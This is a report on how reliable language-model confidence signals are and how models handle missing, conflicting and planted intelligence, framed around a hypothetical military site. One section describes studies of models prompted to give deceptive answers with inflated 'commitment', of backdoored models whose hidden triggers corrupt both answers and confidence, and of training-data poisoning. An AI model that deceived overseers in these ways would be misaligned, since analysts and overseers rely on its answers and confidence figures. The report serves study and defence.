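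Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested five fairly small models on 22,267 factual questions, before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Before the training, each model gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95%. Afterwards, each gave between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times. For Mistral-7B, 96% of the answers with at least that probability were right before the training and 75% after it. The chat format explains some of the increase, but three of the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many of these errors as their untuned versions when given plain text to complete.

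Reasoning in writing before answering also distorts a model's token probabilities. The model has usually settled on an answer during the reasoning, so it gives the final answer's tokens probabilities near 1 even if the reasoning was a guess. Many commercial services withhold token probabilities or return very few of them.

### Asking for a percentage

A chatbot will state its confidence as a percentage if the user asks, but it generates that number as text, like the rest of its answer. The number could therefore reflect the model's writing style rather than how likely the answer is to be correct.

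A language model's stated confidence seems to reflect a signal inside the model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) summarises research showing that models compute a confidence signal while they answer, store it near the answer, and retrieve it when a user asks for a figure. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a model's internal state just before its answer accounted for 39% of the variation in its stated confidence. But the same internal state separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. A stated percentage can therefore report the internal signal accurately and still be a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

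The reliability of these percentages depends heavily on the model. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies. For its most confident answers, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. Small models do much worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. This matters for any unit that has to run a small model on its own hardware.

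Choosing the most accurate model doesn't guarantee good confidence estimates. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which put 200 questions to 15 leading models, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. Two models beat the human tester, so models can state their confidence well, at least on multiple-choice questions.

Sometimes a model asked for its confidence doesn't produce a usable number. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) studied models that answer questions about degraded images, a task similar to reading a poor satellite picture. In a pilot with one of them, SmolVLM, the best of three prompts got a readable number on one item out of five.

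There is also little reason to expect good calibration on general questions to carry over to Site K. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that calibration may transfer poorly to specialised subjects, and its tests left out claims whose truth changes over time. A claim about the location of a mobile battery is specialised, and its truth changes when the battery moves.

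### Hedging words

A model may write "probably" or "it appears that" without anyone asking for a number. The official ranges don't apply to these words, but a model could still use them consistently in its own way. If a particular model always used "perhaps" when its internal confidence was 70%, software could convert the word to that number.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions to see whether each model's hedges consistently matched its own internal confidence. They estimated the model's confidence in each sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many contradicted the sentence. They then averaged these estimates across all the sentences that contained a given hedge.

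Within one set of questions, the averages were fairly stable. The confidence a hedge implied was off by 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages from one set to another, the error grew to between 12 and 29 points. The hedges also implied similar levels of confidence, so "probably" and "possibly" might differ by very little.

Most models kept their hedges in roughly the same order from one set to the next, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Telling models that they had good insight into their own uncertainty made the hedges even harder to tell apart.

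A hedge in a model's summary therefore carries about one bit of information. An analyst can take it as a sign that the model would answer less consistently if asked again, but shouldn't read "likely" as 55–80%. The test measured how well a model's answers agreed with each other, so even a perfect match between its hedging words and that agreement would not have shown that the answers were true.

### Sampling answers and comparing their meaning

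That kind of agreement is also a method in its own right. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ask a model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. Their method has three steps:

1. Software gives the model the same question ten times. The answers can differ because the model chooses its tokens partly at random.
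2. A language model compares the answers, and software puts two in the same group if each logically implies the other. "SAM site" and "air-defence battery" would probably share a group.
3. Software works out the share p of answers in each group and calculates

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Suppose seven of the ten answers about Site K mean "a battery", two mean "a fuel depot" and one means "decoys". The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if all ten meant different things. This method compares meanings because a program that compared wording could also get 2.30 from ten paraphrases of "a battery".

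The score of 0.80 isn't a probability, and it applies to the question rather than to a particular answer, so "a battery" and "decoys" would get the same score. The share of answers in the largest group, 70%, does apply to one answer, but it only measures how often the model gives that answer. A developer would need to test the model on many questions with known answers to find out what accuracy that share corresponds to.

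Intelligence summaries usually contain many claims, so the method needs an extra step. Farquhar and colleagues have a model split a passage into separate claims and write questions that each claim would answer, then sample new answers to those questions. This worked on 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, though it requires running the model several times for each claim.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 on short answers across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.69 for a comparable score based on wording. Those models were from 2023, and the method has done much worse on some newer ones. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested it on GPT-5.4 with seven sets of questions. Its AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.51 on four of them, no better than chance, and at most 0.63 on the others.

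Semantic entropy fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Pawar and colleagues found that 39% to 99% of wrongly answered questions, depending on the question set, produced a single group of answers and therefore an entropy of zero. Huang and colleagues resampled their chatbots' wrong answers that had at least 95% probability, and 68% gave the same false name every time. The AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.78 for the models before chatbot training and 0.51 afterwards.

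Some of the failure in Pawar's tests may come from grouping answers by a numerical similarity score with a cut-off, rather than by logical implication. On a set of financial summaries, the groups gave an AUROC of 0.49, while a measure that used the same similarity scores without a cut-off reached 0.75. The answers evidently differed in ways that were lost when the cut-off was applied. The same mistake could occur with military reports, since "two launchers at Site K" and "six launchers at Site K" are almost the same sentence.

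Word probabilities catch some of the errors that agreement misses. In the single-group cases, they tended to show more uncertainty for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven sets. But 21% to 56% of the wrong answers in those cases still looked more certain than a typical right one, depending on the set. No method that Pawar and colleagues tried was best everywhere.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They explicitly exclude consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned in training and answers that mislead in pursuit of a reward. In the terms used for military data, the method detects some noise and no deception. If the enemy has staged the scene at Site K, the reports all describe a battery, and ten sampled answers will very likely agree that there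 is one. Those answers come from one model reading one set of reports, so they don't confirm each other.

### Classifiers on internal activations

A model's *activations* are the intermediate numbers that it computes while it processes a particular text. A developer can train a small program, often called a probe, to predict from them whether an answer is right. The developer collects questions with known answers, runs the model on them, saves the activations from one stage of the computation and marks each answer right or wrong. A standard formula for the probe is

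confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of activations, and training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that right answers score high and wrong ones low. For a new question, the probe needs only one run of the model.

A probe can catch errors that the model repeats consistently, because it learns from marked answers and doesn't rely on disagreement among the model's answers. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested this on questions that invite common misconceptions, where probes had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.92, against 0.58 for semantic entropy. Some signs also suggest that the right answer is often present inside the model even when its output is wrong. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* found that in 16% to 47% of wrong outputs, depending on the model, the correct answer had a probability of at least 20%.

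Other results are much weaker. Huang and colleagues compared confident right answers with confident wrong ones, stage by stage, and found that the two developed in almost the same way, with no early warning in the wrong ones. Farquhar and colleagues trained a probe that did well on questions like those in its training data and poorly on other kinds. The probe may have learned which topics the model tends to get wrong, which is useful only while the topics stay the same.

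A military service would have to train its probe on old cases and use it in a new war, and probes handle that kind of change badly. The labels on the old cases could be wrong too. If analysts never discovered that a past "battery" was a decoy, the probe will learn to treat answers that make the same kind of mistake as correct. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which suppliers of closed commercial models don't normally give.

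### Rewarding honest confidence

Kalai and colleagues argue that models bluff because developers reward bluffing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined are scored this way. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

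"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses 3 points with a target of 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points with a target of 90%. A model that is 80% likely to be right should therefore answer in the first case and abstain in the second.

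Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, whose work had funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reward the confidence figure itself. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. It earns one point if the answer is correct, minus the squared error of the confidence:

reward if right = 1 − (1 − q)²

reward if wrong = −q²

If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

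p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so reporting the true probability gives the highest expected reward, p². Suppose a model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. Reporting 60% gives an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.27 for reporting 90% and 0.20 for reporting 100%. An alternative answer with a 30% chance of being right would give at most 0.09. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting the true probability that it is.

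Both parts of the rule are necessary. Without the point for a right answer, a model could get a perfect score by writing nonsense and reporting 0% confidence. Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic score, another common measure, can again encourage nonsense. An honest model with a 50% chance of being right would expect to score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a model that wrote nonsense and reported 0% confidence would score zero. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so no fixed reward for a right answer can always offset it.

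This reward doesn't teach a model to abstain, since p² is above zero for any answer with some chance of being right. But if the model honestly reports 15% confidence, the user can decide whether to rely on the answer, and software can withhold every answer below a confidence threshold that suits the mission.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that each require two paragraphs of evidence. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would learn to lower its confidence when evidence is missing. The table compares their method with other methods on the same kind of question and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

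| Method | AUROC, same task | Calibration error, same task | AUROC, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage after ordinary training | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Word probabilities | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Probe on activations | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Second model trained to check answers | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Confidence training | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

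Accuracy was 62% with confidence training and 63% with ordinary training. Word probabilities ranked the answers slightly better on the original task but were far too high. A developer could use past results to correct the overestimates, as long as new questions resembled the old ones.

On unfamiliar tasks, the trained model's confidence was still off by 21 points on average, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same reward and adds confidence estimates from the model's reasoning. A military version would need thousands of questions with known answers, and these are scarcest where deception succeeded.

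### When the model's own answer is deceptive

All of these methods assume that the model is trying to answer correctly. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) studied models that give misleading answers, either because a prompt tells them to or because a scenario puts them under pressure. After each answer, the model rated how likely the answer was to be correct ("belief") and how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged ("commitment").

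The two ratings diverged when prompts asked for a false answer. Three models reported average belief of 5% to 12% but commitment of 21% to 52%. Telling one of them, Qwen3-32B, to report the highest confidence it could justify raised its commitment on one set of scenarios from 44% to 85%, while belief stayed below 10%. If asked a vague question such as "How confident are you?", a model could report belief, commitment or a mixture of the two.

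The difference between belief and commitment matters to readers, because in 78% of pairs of deceptive answers, people said they would rather follow the one with higher commitment. Low belief is the more useful signal for an overseer. When no prompt had asked for falsehood, low belief separated deceptive answers from others with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.88 in two models. An analyst who wants a percentage should therefore ask how likely the claim is to be true, ideally in a new conversation without the original instructions. When Asad and colleagues did this, belief in the deceptive answers usually stayed low.

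The confidence signal can disappear if someone has tampered with the model's training. The team tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. On average, two of these models reported 84% and 87% belief in their false answers. In one of them, none of the confidence measures did better than chance. An enemy who could corrupt a model's training might therefore corrupt both its answers and its confidence.

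### What the number is about

A confidence figure for Site K can express doubt about the world (whether a battery is there now), the evidence (whether the reports are complete, current and genuine), or the model's own competence (whether it read and combined the reports correctly). The methods above mix these kinds of doubt together. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy doesn't separate randomness in the data from a lack of information, and Damani and colleagues note that their reward doesn't either.

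Some confidence estimates are only about whether a model can do a task, not whether a claim is true. For example, in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. Its average estimate was 62%, but it succeeded on about 10%. Some of the gap comes from the selection, since a model that picks problems by its own estimates will tend to pick those it has overestimated. But analysts make the same selection when they pass on only the answers that a model is sure of.

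Different doubts about the evidence at Site K can produce the same confidence estimate. With a 30% chance of staging, the probability of a battery given the image and the intercept is 44%. Suppose the model reads such reports correctly 98% of the time, and a misread report leaves the probability at its starting value of 20%. The result is 0.98 × 0.44 + 0.02 × 0.20, still about 44%. Now suppose the enemy can't stage anything, so correctly read reports would justify 89%, but the speaker's dialect means the model reads them correctly only 35% of the time. The result is 0.35 × 0.89 + 0.65 × 0.20, which is also about 44%. The planner needs a source outside the enemy's control in the first case and a linguist in the second.

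The first case also shows that a model can be justifiably confident about what a document says even when the document is wrong. If the transcript contains the words "the battery is at Site K", the model need only copy them. Their token probabilities will be high, repeated samples will agree, and a probe trained on questions about documents will probably score the answer as correct. Kalai and colleagues distinguish errors that contradict the prompt from errors that contradict reality. A faithful summary of a planted report makes only the second kind of error. Confidence training could reinforce the problem if a service marked answers as correct whenever they matched its files. The model's confidence would then reflect how likely an answer is to match the files, rather than how likely it is to be true.

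A tag could keep the doubts apart like this, with invented figures:

| Part of the tag | Entry for Site K | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| World | 44% that a battery is there now | Bayes' rule, using the evidence and competence entries |
| Evidence | Image and intercept both describe a battery; 30% chance of staging if there is none; post may be a copy | Provenance tag and the analyst's judgment |
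| Competence | Model read 196 of 200 similar reports correctly | Tests on reports with known content |
| Model's raw score | Stated 97%; ten samples agreed, entropy 0 | The model's output |

The raw score stays in the record so that investigators can check it later, but the planner should not see it as the probability of a battery. The separate entries also show how much each further check would change the estimate. Having a linguist confirm the model's reading would move the 44% by less than one percentage point, while ruling out staging would raise it to 88%.

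## How language models respond to missing, conflicting and false reports

A model that reads 98% of clear reports correctly may do much worse when reports have gaps or contradict each other. Its accuracy on clear reports is then the wrong figure for the competence entry in a confidence tag. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far performance falls on military scenarios.

Li and colleagues built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, replaced the names of countries, places and weapons with general descriptions, and discarded any scenario that a model seemed to have memorised. Nine models wrote a plan for each remaining scenario. Three were leading commercial models, three were large open-weight models, which anyone can download, and three were small enough to run on a laptop. Each plan could earn up to ten points: three for choosing the right targets, three for allocating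 forces, two for timing and two for protecting friendly troops. Three AI judges scored each plan using checklists from experts in military law. The researchers averaged the scores and converted them to a scale from 0 to 1.

They then altered the same scenarios in two ways. To simulate missing information, they removed sentences at rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. To simulate contradictory intelligence, they replaced tactical details at the same rates with conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources.

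Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the nine models, scored 0.84 on the intact scenarios. Its score fell to 0.82 with 20% of the information missing and 0.74 with 40% missing, then more sharply to 0.52 with 60% missing. With 40% of the details contradictory, it scored 0.48, a loss more than three times as large as with 40% missing.

The models seldom became more cautious or asked for clarification as more information went missing. When details about terrain and civilians were missing but troop numbers remained, the models often decided by comparing troop numbers alone. When reports conflicted, the models tended to pick one account, apparently arbitrarily, and ignore the other. A plan that omits the conflict is worse for a commander than a poor plan that mentions it, because the commander has no reason to look for the second account.

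These scores are limited evidence about confidence tags because they measure plans, and a model could write a bad plan while correctly stating low confidence in it. The scoring has no category for asking for more reconnaissance, so a sensible request may have lowered the score. Part of the fall was also unavoidable. Any officer would plan worse after losing 60% of the briefing, and where a false detail replaced a true one, the briefing may no longer have contained the truth. Only scores from human officers given the same damaged briefings could show how much of the fall was due to the models.

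The three judges (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2) were also among the nine models tested, so each scored its own plans. That makes comparisons between models doubtful, but it matters less for the falls in score, since the same judges scored each model before and after the data was damaged. In a check on 27 scenarios, the judges agreed with human experts 85% to 93% of the time on whether plans broke the laws of war, but the check did not cover whether the plans were good.

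Li and colleagues ran their tests in January and February 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. In another 2026 study, *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou asked models about 11 moments early in that year's war with Iran, using only information that was public at each moment. The models reasoned more reliably about economics and logistics than about ambiguous political situations involving many actors. The study didn't vary how much information was missing or false, so its results can't be used to update the *WARBENCH* figures.

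### When a needed fact is missing

Sometimes a model should respond to a gap by abstaining, which means declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question was how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. Larger models abstained hardly more often than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without it. They often invented the missing fact, even after expressing doubt in their written reasoning.

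*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models recognise that information is missing but answer anyway. DeepSeek-R1-Distill identified missing information in its reasoning for 45% of unanswerable questions but abstained on only 19%. For Qwen3-Thinking the figures were 53% and 21%.

They then tried three remedies. One was a written instruction to check first whether any necessary information was missing. Another was ordinary reinforcement learning on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. The third, Judge-Then-Solve, trained the model to begin by writing a verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable", and to stop if it was "unanswerable".

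| Method | DeepSeek: abstained when it should | DeepSeek: right on answerable questions | Qwen3: abstained when it should | Qwen3: right on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 18.6% | 91.8% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Written instruction | 52.7% | 89.1% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 52.7% | 90.3% | 63.6% | 96.1% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 86.8% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

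After Judge-Then-Solve, both models abstained in over 99% of the cases where they detected a gap. Qwen3 still answered more than a quarter of the unanswerable questions because it did not detect that anything was missing. The written instruction alone produced 45 of Qwen3's 51 points of improvement, so a unit that cannot retrain that model could still get most of the benefit. For DeepSeek, the instruction produced only about half of the improvement.

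The reward used in this training would need to change for military work. Its main part is +1 for a correct answer or a justified abstention, −1 for abstaining on an answerable question, and 0 for a wrong or unsupported answer. Suppose a question has a 40% chance of being answerable, and the model gets answerable questions right 90% of the time. Answering then scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 on average, while abstaining scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20, so the reward favours answering even though a necessary fact is probably missing. A penalty for unsupported answers would correct this.

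Some newer models abstain much more often than others, but mainly for reasons other than a missing answer. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. They then asked each question again with the right answer replaced by another wrong one. ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time when the right answer was available and 74% when it was not. Claude Fable 5.1's abstention rate rose from 36% to 47%. The average rise across all eight models was only 5 percentage points, and two ChatGPT 5.6 models almost never abstained in either case.

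Astra is only about 1.2 times as likely to abstain when the right answer is missing as when it is available, so an abstention is very weak evidence that the answer is missing. The figures from Wilcox and colleagues imply that when the right answer was available and Astra answered, it was right about nine times in ten, compared with about half the time for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra. Astra's abstentions therefore still have some use, but they seem to reflect how hard the question was for Astra more than whether the options included the answer. No expert checked the questions, and removing an option from a list is not quite the same as losing a report.

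### False passages and confident errors

A model might notice the gap left by a missing report, but a false report fills that gap. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) compared how three fairly small models answered questions when given no supporting passage, a correct passage, or a misleading passage written by another model. They used 3,000 general-knowledge questions for the misleading passages and sampled 15 answers per question in each condition. Many questions moved towards 15 right answers out of 15 with correct passages, and many moved towards none with misleading ones.

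Zhou and colleagues then looked at questions that a model usually got right without help and usually got wrong after reading a misleading passage. They calculated the model's uncertainty from the scores it gave to the most likely next tokens. Uncertainty stayed low or fell in all three models, even though the passages contradicted what the models had learned in training. Software that relied on these token scores, or on agreement among repeated answers, would therefore have given many of the false answers a high confidence tag.

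The prompt told the models to answer strictly from the supplied sources, which partly explains their answers. The experiment doesn't show what they would have done if asked to judge whether the passage was true. But the prompt came from Microsoft's guidance for retrieval systems, so the result may well apply to tools already in use.

Site K would probably be a harder case. The answer to a general-knowledge question may appear thousands of times in a model's training data, but the location of a mobile battery last week would not appear there at all. A planted report about the battery would therefore not contradict anything the model learned in training.

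### Source labels, repetition and the look of rigour

An analyst would want a model to give an anonymous post less weight than a report from a source with a good record. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether source labels have this effect on 13 open-weight models. They wrote pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and events, with each pair disagreeing on one fact. They measured the probability that a model gave to each version of that fact, then added source names and measured how much the probabilities changed.

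Most models gave the most weight to government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social-media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Labels therefore affect the answer, but the models had no information about a source beyond its label, and anyone can put a ministry's name on a document. The ranking is also unsuitable for war because the enemy's defence ministry is a government source too. A military system should attach the labels itself, using records it has checked.

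Repetition easily overrode the labels. When Schuster and colleagues showed the models a government table once and a social-media user's table twice, the models switched to the social-media version. The second copy shifted the probability toward that version by 30 percentage points on average, although it came from the same user. Two copies from different users shifted it by 34 points, but a single table that named both users as its sources shifted it by only 6 points.

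The models were therefore responding mostly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources. At Site K, the post and five reposts returned by a search could outweigh a better report. Merging the copies into one entry would prevent that, but the model might then give too little weight to a second, independent witness listed in the same entry. Software that combines likelihood ratios using the provenance graph can treat reposts and independent witnesses differently.

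These experiments used descriptive labels, so they don't show whether a model would understand "B3" or treat an F as missing information. They also didn't test whether models give old reports less weight. The closest evidence on dates comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, who included questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained. Models that were more accurate on the other questions tended to abstain less on these. Having ordinary software read the dates and calculate the effect of a report's age is safer than leaving this to the model.

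The way a report presents its evidence also matters. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a message thread in which four sources estimated the same quantity. In the key comparisons, one source disagreed with the rest, and its message included either no supporting analysis, or valid statistics, or impossible statistics. One impossible statistic was a margin of error about 50 times too small for a survey of 2,400 customers.

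All six models identified that error at least 95% of the time when they reviewed the claim by itself, though they did much worse on a subtler error in marketing data. Within the thread, they mostly failed to use this ability. Adding impossible statistics to a description of sound methods gave the source about 74% of the extra influence that valid statistics did. Pradhan and Goley measured influence as

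influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (lone source's estimate − average of the others)

Influence is 0 if the model follows the majority and 1 if it follows the lone source. In one run, the other sources put customer retention at about 82% and the lone source put it at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the margin of error looked suspicious, then settled on 52% to 55%, an influence of 0.8 to 0.9. An enemy who can write a professional-looking assessment may therefore gain influence without forging a source label. However, technical jargon from the wrong field gave a source almost no extra influence.

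### How false material gets in

False material can reach a model through the documents it reads, its sensors or its training data. Documents are probably the easiest route, because many military systems collect news and social-media posts that anyone can write. Krohley warns in *Anchoring Intelligence* (2025) that AI agents can now run thousands of fake accounts at once and produce satellite images of deployments that never happened. Krohley gives no case in which such an image misled an American military platform, so this part of the warning is a forecast. Krohley's proposed remedy, structured reports from people on the ground, would at least add a channel that an online campaign can't reach.

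An enemy can corrupt sensor data by staging a scene, sending false signals to the sensor or altering the file afterwards. Digital signatures help only against altered files.

Corrupted training data is harder to trace because it does not appear as a document in an answer's provenance graph. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* describes how such data could make a recognition program mistake friendly forces for something else, though as a possibility rather than a reported incident. It also argues that American reliance on open, commercial and foreign-derived datasets adds to the danger.

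There is better evidence that propaganda gets into the training data of language models. In *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense, the analyst Mark Ginsberg cites an Atlantic Council audit of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. The audit found material from a pro-Kremlin network, and a major open-weight model reproduced some of the propaganda almost word for word. Ginsberg also cites a study in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a large model. But the study's main attack made models write gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is much simpler than slanting their assessments of a war.

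Training data can also mislead by omission. Ginsberg points to Iran's internet shutdown, limits on reporting in Israel and the Gulf states, and American pressure on satellite companies to publish less. A model could learn a one-sided account of the region even if every document it trains on is accurate.

Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that mixing secret, commercial and open data makes a system both more useful and more exposed. Exposure does grow with the number of feeds. If each feed has an independent 2% chance of being corrupt, a system that draws on 20 of them has a 33% chance of including at least one corrupt feed. The article's own example, the false report about the Chinese ship, is weaker support because nobody has reported that an adversary planted anything in that case.

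Extra feeds can also expose a deception if the enemy does not control all of them. Whether mixing feeds helps depends largely on how the system handles them. If it blends them into one summary, a single planted post can affect a conclusion that appears to rest on secret intelligence. Keeping each feed separate and labelled lets an analyst remove a suspect one and check what the others support.

### Telling the model how good each source is

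The easiest remedy is to instruct the model. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the credibility of sources and not to let repetition influence them. This weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking of sources. *ConflictScore* (2026) had a model rate the trustworthiness of its documents before rewriting its answers, and the model's score on a test of common misconceptions rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

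Pradhan and Goley told models to check that each source's statistics were consistent, and then gave them a checklist naming the exact errors to look for. They conclude that the prompts produced blanket scepticism, because models that gave less weight to impossible statistics also gave less to valid ones. But their figures show that two models reduced the weight of impossible statistics much more. With the general instruction, Claude Opus 4.5 reduced the influence of impossible statistics from 0.67 to 0.43, and of valid ones only from 0.68 to 0.63. With the checklist, GPT-5.4 went from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics and from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones. Qwen 32B gave both kinds more weight after reading the checklist, so an instruction like this needs testing on the particular model that will receive it. The checklist also depends on knowing a deception's flaws in advance, which a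 service rarely does.

Software can also apply the grades before any documents reach the model. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's relevance to the question by a reliability weight for its type of source. In a test on 120 health documents, this made the search return fewer planted documents. The planted documents came from source types with low weights, so the test doesn't cover an enemy who plants a story in a trusted outlet. The method could also hide good evidence. If a first-time informant at Site K got a low weight, their report might never reach the model, and the answer wouldn't show that anything was missing.

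The value of credibility scores depends heavily on who assigns them. *ReliableRAG* (2026) describes a system that uses such scores to choose its evidence, and tests it with three false documents per question, all supporting the same wrong answer. In the ideal version of the test, every genuine document gets a 10 and every false one a 1. This sets an upper limit on what scoring can achieve, because a successful deception would get a high score. In the other version, a model assigns the scores, which is closer to what a headquarters would face.

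### Training a model to resist repetition

Schuster and colleagues got much better results from training than from instructions. They made a copy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, and trained it on 1,500 pairs of conflicting tables so that repeating a table would no longer change its answer. The training minimised

loss = 0.2 × D(without repetition) + 0.8 × D(with repetition)

Each D measures how far the copy's answer probabilities are from those the original model gives without repetition. The first term preserves the original model's use of source labels, and the second makes the copy answer as if it had seen each table only once.

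This training, together with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repeating an unlabelled table that contradicted a government source from 45.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. In conflicts between government and social-media sources, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points. The training had used only newspapers and private individuals, so the improvement carried over to new types of source.

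The training has only been tried on one small model, with tidy tables and a choice between two answers. It also taught the model to keep its existing ranking of sources, including any mistakes in it. It didn't distinguish a copied table from an independent witness who reports the same fact. A service could instead train the model on examples where the provenance tag marks which reports are copies, and reward it for counting only the independent ones.

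### Listing conflicts and comparing separate answers

Since models tend to follow one account and ignore the other, one remedy is to make them list the conflicts before they reach a conclusion. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) asks a model to name the type of conflict among its search results and uses that label to guide the answer. Even with definitions and examples, four models named the right type only 53% to 61% of the time. In military use, a model that labelled a deception as an outdated report would lead the analyst to look for a newer image, which would show the same decoys.

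It seems safer to ask the model to list the conflicting statements and their sources, without asking for a diagnosis. The success of Judge-Then-Solve suggests that requiring a model to make a judgment before it answers can change what it does, although Gu and colleagues tested missing facts, not conflicting ones. Even if the list doesn't improve the model's answer, it gives the analyst both accounts.

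*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) describes a method in which the model answers from each passage or small group of passages separately, and software then combines the answers. Suppose eight of ten passages produce the answer "battery" and two produce "fuel depot". An enemy who corrupts two of the ten can at most narrow the count to six against four. If the model read all ten in one prompt, a single persuasive forgery could change the answer. The paper's algorithms can certify, for a given question, how well the system will perform with a set number of corrupted passages.

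The guarantee concerns the number of corrupted passages, so how software groups documents matters. If every document at Site K were its own group, five reposts would get five votes. The provenance graph allows a better division, with the image in one group, the intercept and all versions of the post in another, and the informant in a third. If the enemy staged both the scene and the radio traffic, two of the three groups would still agree on a falsehood, and the 1/d limit would still apply to them. But the informant's disagreement would be visible, whereas a single summary might omit it.

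Separating documents into groups also makes errors more likely when an answer depends on combining them. For example, a model working from a group that lacks the report of a battery's departure will give the wrong answer, even if it reasons correctly from the reports it has. Software can reduce this problem by keeping reports from the same channel together and comparing their dates before it counts the answers.

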